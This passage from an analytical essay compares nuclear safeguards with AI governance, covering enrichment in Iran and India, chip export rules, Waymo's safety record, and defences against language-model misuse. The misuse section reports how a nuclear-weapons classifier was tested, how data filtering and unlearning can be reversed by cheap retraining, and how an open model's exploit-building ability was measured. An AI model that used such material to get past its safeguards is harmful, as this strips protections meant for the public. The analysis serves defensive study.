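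India had not joined the treaty, and it maintained that it had kept its promise to Canada because this was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The idea seemed less strange then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging craters and releasing natural gas, and the treaty itself provides for members to share in the benefits of such explosions. But nobody could have settled the question by examining India's device, because at that stage the same explosive could be used for either peaceful or military purposes.

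Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. These measures moved the restrictions to an earlier stage, where outsiders could still tell a power program from a weapons program.

Three decades later, as part of a 2006 deal with the United States, India divided its nuclear plants into a civilian list and a military list and agreed to open the civilian plants to inspection. Some reactors on the civilian list have the same basic design as reactors on the military list. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that the facilities and material under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use in 2024. This conclusion does not cover the plants on India's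 military list.

### Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent

Iran, unlike India, belongs to the treaty, and inspectors could follow much of what it did. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and kept only a small stockpile. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, far above what ordinary power reactors need.

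Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

Iran's only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr, did not need this uranium because Russia supplies its fuel. Iran's centrifuges also could not have kept the plant running. Holdren puts their capacity before the strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units a year, while Bushehr needs about 150,000. In theory, that capacity was still enough for several bombs a year.

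Holdren thinks Iran probably had several motives, including the option of a weapon, insurance against losing Russian fuel, and a start on fuelling future reactors. A government may not have decided among such aims. Its intentions would then be unclear even from a perfect measurement of its uranium, which would show only what it could do.

Since the strikes, inspectors have been unable to monitor most of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have since visited only Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency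 that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran refuses to discuss further inspections while the United States threatens to attack it.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and has not been settled. In June, American officials read out a draft memorandum that would have Iran at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution reverses enrichment, and for nearly two decades American power plants burned fuel made by diluting uranium from Soviet warheads. In November, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, ruled out sending the uranium abroad. On 21 November, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over the stockpile.

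For four years, other governments knew roughly how much uranium enriched to 60 per cent Iran had. This gave them a long warning but did not make Iran stop. The uranium is still as easy to measure, but nobody can currently reach it to do so.

### A separation partly built

Nuclear electricity can be separated from nuclear weapons because bomb material is scarce, measurable and slow to produce, and because governments pay inspectors to measure it. The separation is partly physical, since reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and plutonium, unlike software, cannot be copied.

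The scarcity, however, is in the ability to enrich uranium, which few countries have, not in uranium itself. AI Frontiers describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but companies mine uranium on several continents. The IAEA's full safeguards begin only when the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

Governments have tried to keep it that way by making enrichment unnecessary for everyone else. In 2007 Russia set up an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, in which Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took shares. Since 2010 the site has also held a fuel bank, a reserve that the IAEA can draw on to supply other countries. At several such shared plants, the partners receive enriched uranium but no access to the technology. More reliable supplies give a country less civilian reason to build its own plant.

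The separation between civilian and military nuclear technology thus comes partly from treaties, export rules and commercial contracts. Even if there is no ready-made line between good and bad uses of AI, people might still be able to draw one.

### Chips compared with uranium

The most developed attempt to build a similar control for AI uses advanced chips. Silicon is abundant, like uranium ore, but few companies can turn it into advanced chips. AI Frontiers notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, that TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that Nvidia dominates their design. This supply chain is at least as concentrated as uranium enrichment. Chips are also physical goods, so customs officers can look for them in shipments and inspectors could count them in data centres.

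In other ways a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A reactor's owner must keep buying fuel, which gives the supplier continuing influence, but a chip can work for years without any help from its maker. Chips are also harder to inspect than centrifuges. An inspector can test whether a centrifuge's uranium has been enriched past the 5 per cent mark, but the same chip can train a translation system one month and a hacking tool the next, and an inspector who examined the hardware afterwards would see no difference.

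Trained models create a bigger problem. Training one may take a company tens of thousands of chips and several months, but the result is a set of files that can fit on a few hard drives. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without training it, using far fewer chips than the training took.

Nuclear knowledge can also be copied. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he worked for a contractor to Urenco, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the buyers still had to build the centrifuges and run them for years to enrich uranium. Someone who steals an AI model gets the equivalent of the enriched uranium, and can copy the model at almost no cost.

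Efficiency improves in both fields, but with different effects. The World Nuclear Association reports that gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, while modern centrifuges use about 50. This fiftyfold saving made smaller plants practical, and they are easier to hide. But a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 separative work units with either method, so inspectors have a fixed quantity to work with.

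Nobody knows of a similar fixed quantity in AI. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years they would need 1/32 as much, and a limit designed to catch the original project would miss the new one. A government could lower the limit each year, but the limit would then cover more and more ordinary businesses.

AI Frontiers also expects Chinese companies to catch up with today's chip suppliers eventually, so export controls can only provide a temporary lead. That is probably right, but nuclear controls have also often only delayed determined governments, such as Pakistan's and North Korea's. A delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to prepare.

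### Renting chips abroad

A power company has to receive its uranium physically, but an AI company can use chips on another continent over the internet. A Chinese developer could therefore rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on such arrangements. According to BIS (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to a law firm's summary (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote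 Access*, 2026).

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022, would reach it. This threshold is the closest thing AI has to a significant quantity, and someone could likewise try to evade it by splitting a large amount into smaller ones. The IAEA watches for "protracted diversion", in which a state removes many small amounts that add up to one significant quantity. The American rule similarly adds together the chips in linked data centres that work as a single system. A customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected companies, but would find it harder to train one large model that way.

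The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from that requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

These controls separate customers by nationality rather than by how they use the chips. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory would face the same threshold. Enforcement depends heavily on what exporters and data centre operators know about their customers, because there is no international inspectorate to check.

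The same rule deleted the export category for model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. Inspection of uranium becomes stricter as the material gets closer to a bomb, whereas American export rules for AI now have detailed controls on the chips and no special category for the finished model.

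This may simply reflect what governments can enforce, since officials can stop chips at a port but would struggle to stop a file. Once a model has spread, chip controls can limit how many copies people run, but they cannot separate its good uses from its bad ones. Its uses depend on what information it can provide, which developers can try to limit by filtering its training data, and on what people do with its answers.

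## Driverless cars: AI with a single task

Advanced chips are hard to control partly because they can run software for any purpose. A driverless car also depends on AI, but its AI has one job. Developers train neural networks to recognise pedestrians and predict where they will walk, and nobody can read the rules the networks learn. If engineering norms fail for AI just because it is AI, they should fail for these cars too.

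The main American example is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its cars are at "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation, so they drive without human supervision but only under set conditions, such as in a particular area and in certain types of weather. A car that meets something unusual can send staff a request for advice by radio link. If it can't continue, it slows down and stops.

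### The safety case

According to Waymo, the main claim in a safety case for driverless cars is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers break the risk down into separate hazards, set a criterion for each, and collect evidence that a new version meets the criteria before they release it.

Suppose one hazard is a cyclist who rides through a red light. The criterion might be that the car avoids a collision at least as often as a sober, attentive human driver, and the evidence might be thousands of simulated encounters. Waymo uses a model of such a driver as a standard. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

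Developers don't have failure rates for the parts of a neural network, so they have to test the whole system in the situations it will meet. This is feasible because engineers can list most of what happens on a city street. They may still leave something out or set a criterion too low, and the company does most of this work itself, much as Boeing tested its own assumption about pilots. Outsiders therefore need to see what happens on the road.

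### What companies must report

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report any crash that causes injury or damage. A federal order has required similar reports nationwide since 2021 when the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. In one report from October 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. Waymo had to report the crash because two people in the speeding car went to hospital.

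Companies that hide facts risk a penalty. In San Francisco in 2023, a vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise did not fully report the crash, so the federal regulator imposed a consent order on the company. The crash was enough to shut down Cruise's programme.

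The federal order on reporting crashes has gaps. The insurers' research body IIHS points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies need not report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can work out a company's crash rate unless it volunteers the figure. Waymo does, but most of its competitors don't. Tesla also blacks out its description of each crash. Because the order covers crashes, a company may not have to report a car that drives onto a closed road without hitting anything.

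### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
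|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 180.

The comparison group is everyone who drives an ordinary passenger vehicle in those areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo takes the data on human crashes from police records and leaves out freeways, where its own mileage is still small. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

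Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figure. The correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Other differences are harder to correct for. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, and its cities get little snow. Its cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, though that cannot explain why airbags open so much less often.

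In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separately compared Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles. They read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. They relied on Waymo's mileage figures, so the check is not completely independent.

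The two analyses appear to differ more in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes and the IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes. They counted different kinds of crash in different years. Geography probably also contributes to the difference, because the IIHS compared Waymo's cars, which then drove mostly in the crowded city, with people driving across a much wider region.

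Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not make a car "safe". Beating that average is a much easier standard than the one for airliners. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports more than 39,000 road deaths in a recent year. That is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in 2.7 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. An aircraft maker has to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Makers of driverless cars can prove their safety on the road partly because society tolerates so many deaths from human driving.

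### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo's mileage is less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many crashes would be expected in that distance. The expected number of injury crashes is large. A fleet with no injury crashes would need to drive only 800,000 miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse than the human drivers in Waymo's comparison.

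Deaths are much rarer. Dividing 3 by the national death rate, as in the section on aircraft, shows that a fleet would need about 246 million miles without a death. At the slightly lower rate of a decade ago, 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would need 275 million. If nobody had died, Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough at the current rate and just short at the older one.

At least two people died in crashes involving Waymos during the period and in the five areas that the data cover. On 19 January 2025, an SUV crashed at high speed into cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person (Understanding AI, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown in front of another car, and died. A man also died in Dallas in August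 2026 after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026), but that was after the data's period and outside its five areas.

The 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate is 3 divided by the mileage when there are no deaths, and about 6.3 divided by the mileage when there are two. For Waymo, with two deaths, the limit is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national rate. Waymo would have to reach about 516 million miles without a third death to bring the limit down to the national rate. At the national rate, Waymo's actual mileage would produce 3.3 deaths on average, but there would be two or fewer about a third of the time by chance alone.

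Waymo appears to have caused neither crash. If only deaths that its cars caused count, the total would be zero and the upper limit would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate. But the human figure would then also have to exclude deaths that no driver caused, such as some of those in which a pedestrian stepped into traffic. If every fatal crash involving a Waymo counts, the matching human figure would be higher than the national rate, which counts a death once even if three vehicles collided. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, which Waymo's data do not include.

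So the record does not yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since similar kinds of crash cause both. The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software, and the newest may be better or worse than the average.

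### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. A driver filmed the attempt, and the video spread on social media.

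California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, but it also paused freeway rides in the other states where it offered them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides that year. The ban stays in place until the company shows that it has fixed the problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026).

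The 82 per cent figure reflects none of this, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries. The regulator acted on near misses, as aviation regulators try to do. It could also ban only freeway driving and let the service continue on city streets, because a car can detect whether it is on a freeway.

Waymo has also had to recall its software. In a software recall, a manufacturer tells the federal regulator about a safety defect and corrects it, usually by sending an update to every car. Waymo issued one in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cameras on buses in Austin had recorded many of the violations, and they recorded more after Waymo updated its software. In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls, and at the end of the month one still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important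 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Outsiders found several of these faults. The regulator or the company then contained them within days, but correcting them was harder. An engineer who replaces a cracked bolt can be fairly sure that the crack is gone, but one who retrains a neural network on pictures of school buses has to test it again to find out what it learned. The cameras in Austin showed that the first repair had not worked.

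### Stopping in the wrong place

Even stopping, the car's fallback, needs careful design, as it did on the railways. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When the Waymo may have contributed to a crash, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

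In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the car was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past the entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo. The car braked but rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. The Cruise car, by contrast, had injured a woman by moving after a crash. Neither staying still nor pulling over is therefore always the right response.

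A fleet can also stop all at once. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go shut down across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. This looks like a common-cause failure. One stopped car is a nuisance, but a safety case that treats each stop as a separate event would leave out the effects of hundreds of cars stopping together.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

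The norms of safety engineering have worked reasonably well for Waymo, though its record may not carry over to other companies. Its cars also avoid some of the difficulties in the four-step argument. Avoiding collisions is a large part of what passengers pay for, so making the cars safer also improves the product, as with train brakes. Few people want to misuse a robotaxi, and the hazards seldom adapt, although the Understanding AI review describes an SUV driver who cut off a Waymo and reversed into it twice.

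Several other features helped, and a general-purpose model has few of them:

| Feature | Driverless car | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive from one place to another | Whatever the user asks |
| Conditions of use | Set areas and road types | Almost any home or workplace |
| Harm | Crashes, usually with damage and witnesses | Often later, elsewhere and unseen |
| Measure of use | Miles | No measure that fits all tasks |
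| Standard of comparison | Human drivers on the same streets | Available for some tasks only |
| Fallback | Stop away from traffic | Depends on the task |
| Withdrawal | The company runs the fleet | Possible unless others hold copies |

The last row has little to do with generality, because Waymo would also lose the ability to recall its driving software if it published the software for anyone to install.

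The lack of a measure of use is a more serious problem. A developer can count conversations, but a million requests for recipes provide no evidence about one request for help with a virus. Counting more conversations would not help, so by the test in the first section this is a difference in kind for any norm that depends on an overall accident rate. This difference comes from the range of tasks, not from the use of neural networks.

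A company that uses a general-purpose model can therefore regain some of these features by giving it one job. A hospital could use a model only to summarise patients' notes. It could then count the errors per thousand summaries, compare that with doctors' error rate, and return to the old method if the model did worse. That record would help other hospitals, but it would not help anyone predict what the same model would do if a stranger asked it to break into the hospital's computers.

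## Language models: one capability with good and bad uses

A general-purpose model that summarises patients' notes for a hospital might also help a criminal break into the hospital's computers. Klyman and Piliero had cases like this in mind when they wrote that no "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. Their claim is too strong if it covers every use of AI. Thousands of programmers look for security flaws every working day, but hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory has a legitimate reason to ask how to design a warhead.

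The best evidence on misuse comes from nuclear weapons, computer security and biology.

### Where a developer can draw a line

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, so its knowledge depends on what that text contains. Developers can search the text for dangerous material and delete it before training, which researchers call data filtering.

A developer can also change how a model answers by training it further to refuse certain requests. A separate program called a classifier, which sorts text into categories much as a spam filter does, can check conversations and stop or report the worrying ones.

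Finally, a developer can control who uses the model. Under tiered access, a vaccine laboratory that has proved its identity might get detailed answers about a virus, while an anonymous user would not.

Each way of separating good uses from bad relies on different information. Someone who filters training data sees only a document and must guess how people might use it. A classifier works on the conversation, which often reveals the user's purpose. Tiered access depends on facts about the user, such as an employer or a licence. If an honest user and a criminal need the same facts and ask the same questions, only information about the user distinguishes them.

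### Nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, spent a year testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list to avoid revealing secrets, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

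Because the NNSA could not share its classified knowledge and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic used the agency's examples to generate hundreds of prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Its only mistakes were missed weapons questions, so about three-quarters of the test questions must have been about weapons.

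Real conversations are nothing like that, which matters for false alarms. If there were 400 prompts, only about 100 were harmless. No false alarms in 100 trials shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3 per cent, by the rule in the section on aircraft. If the true rate is 1 per cent and one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is worrying, the classifier would flag more than 100 harmless conversations for every worrying one it caught.

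The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying questions from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the classifier would work against someone who knew about it and was trying to avoid it.

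The classifier works fairly well even though nuclear technology is dual use, because people who run reactors soon start asking different questions from people who want bombs. A technology's good and bad uses can therefore be separable even when they share the same basic science.

Nuclear weapons are a favourable case for a classifier. Governments have kept much of the design knowledge secret for eighty years, few honest users need it, and one agency can say with authority which questions are worrying. The classifier also does not have to be perfect, because someone whose question is among the 5 per cent it misses still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a weapon.

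### Computer security

Suppose a program sets aside room for 64 letters of a user's name but never checks how long the name is. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory and can change what the program does next. A programmer who wants to repair this flaw and a hacker who wants to exploit it both have to notice the missing check. The programmer then adds a line of code that rejects long names, while the hacker looks for a way to make the program obey new commands.

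Defenders often do some of the same work as hackers. A large program may have thousands of suspected flaws, and a demonstration attack is a good way to convince its owner that one of them is serious. Companies also pay testers to break into their systems. Unlike a criminal, a tester has permission, but a model can't determine that from the code.

Building an attack from a known flaw is partly a separate skill, though. The British and American government institutes that test AI measured this skill in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model is given a flaw and must build a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in an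 engine that Chrome uses to run code from web pages, K3 never got the engine to run code that K3 had chosen. The strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41.

A developer might therefore hope to build a model that is good at finding and repairing flaws but bad at exploiting them. China's government proposed a similar legal distinction in October 2026. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software but only restrict AI tools that help find flaws, as Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

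Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had seen this ability rise with further training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

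The company then compared versions with and without these cuts on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Each version received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

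The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without them the model would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain.

The small effect may mean that general programming skill is most of what a hacker needs. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the model may have retained security material from K3's original training. A developer that removed such material from the start might see a larger drop. Moonshot's test cannot separate these explanations. In either case, the overlap between attack and defence makes it unattractive to extend the filtering to ordinary code, because the developer would soon be removing the material that makes the model a good programmer.

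Moonshot says it does not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, the hacking ability of its open models can rise as fast as that of the best closed models, provided it stays behind them. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

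Defenders can use the closed models during those months to find and repair flaws. That may be enough time for a web browser that updates itself, but not for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in years. Moonshot replies that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. This is a real benefit, but it depends on those organisations acting before attackers do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the institute's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

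### Biology

Filtering has worked better in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates it as effective against some unwanted abilities, and the most thorough test on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter deleted about 8 per cent of the documents, all those containing at least two terms from a list typical of dangerous biology. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged scientific documents for the last phase of training.

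Testing a model on real weapons knowledge would be risky, so the researchers used a public multiple-choice exam on related facts that are harmless on their own. Anyone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

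A filter for dangerous biology would be much less useful if it also removed harmless biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how precise filtering can be. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They deleted individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads, rather than whole documents. If a history of Paris contains one paragraph about cholera treatment, this method removes the medical words and keeps the rest.

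For the same loss of medical knowledge, deleting individual tokens from the training data harmed knowledge of biology less than deleting whole documents. The largest model trained with tokens deleted, which had 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was less effective, making the model only as poor at this as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

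Developers can also remove knowledge through unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it stops giving certain information. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared unlearning with filtering and with their own method, again using medicine as the stand-in. Their method follows every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text with one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. The table gives their results for models of about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much each method raised the model's loss on test questions, compared with no filtering. A higher loss means the model gave the right answers a lower probability.

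| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Retraining needed to restore medicine (million tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleting documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Deleting tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Deleting documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Deleting documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

Every method harmed biology more than the other subjects, as expected given how close it is to medicine. The last column shows how much medical text the model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning harmed medicine the most, but it was almost as easy to reverse as plain filtering. Suppression during training took 20 times as much text to reverse as plain filtering, but that was still only 2 million tokens, which is about 15 or 20 books, or one ten-thousandth of the text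 the model had trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods did. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filtering would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone with suitable text and the skill to use it.

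Maiwald and colleagues studied more specialised models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. When the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predictions about viruses but not about other organisms. But most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and predictions for some others hardly changed. Retraining restored the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest model.

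Whether a filter lasts therefore depends heavily on how easy the deleted material is to get. Anyone can download published biology papers, so deleting them from the training data only modestly delays a determined expert. The deletion is a bigger obstacle for someone who could not recognise the right papers or retrain a model. Outsiders cannot get secret weapons designs, so they have nothing to retrain the model with if those are deleted.

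### Dangerous answers from harmless knowledge

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that removing dangerous documents is not enough, because a model can produce dangerous information by combining harmless ones. Someone who knows all the chemistry taught in high school can work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, so a developer would have to delete high-school chemistry to rule that out. The researchers write that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast, and they warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

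In their example from image generation, developers trained a model only on openly licensed pictures, with no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, and it could still draw something very like him. But the training data included people's own photographs that showed him, such as pictures from Disney World. So the example may be better evidence that it is hard to find every relevant picture than that a model can invent Mickey Mouse from unrelated ones.

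The argument about users is harder to answer. A person who already has most of a recipe for something harmful may ask the model to explain one ordinary chemical reaction. The question is harmless on its own, and a chemistry student might ask it in the same words, so no filter or classifier that looks only at the question could tell the two people apart.

Later experiments count partly against the objection. O'Brien and colleagues' models and Rathi and Radford's scored no better than chance, which suggests they couldn't easily reconstruct what a filter had removed. These were small models, though, and the exams mostly asked for facts. Many facts in biology, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, had to be discovered in a laboratory and can't be derived from general principles. By contrast, a good student can derive the formula of a simple molecule from rules. Filtering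 should therefore work better on rare experimental results than on anything a capable model could deduce.

Filtering also had a larger effect in bigger models, both in Rathi and Radford's work and in Maiwald and colleagues'. That effect is the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, so it can grow even while the filtered models become more capable. In the protein study, larger filtered models were still better than smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, although their developers had removed the viral proteins from the training data. They gained about 36 per cent as much from increased size as the unfiltered models did, with a wide margin of error. That improvement must have come largely from harmless proteins, as Bogen and colleagues would predict.

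Judging from a single test, Kimi K3.1 Pro also fits the objection. It lost some security material but kept its general programming skill and could still exploit most of the flaws.

Filtering also leaves a model able to use dangerous information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. They note that someone who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But a beginner who doesn't understand the passage could learn a good deal from an explanation. Another kind of training made the models worse at using such passages and worked well alongside filtering. No combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

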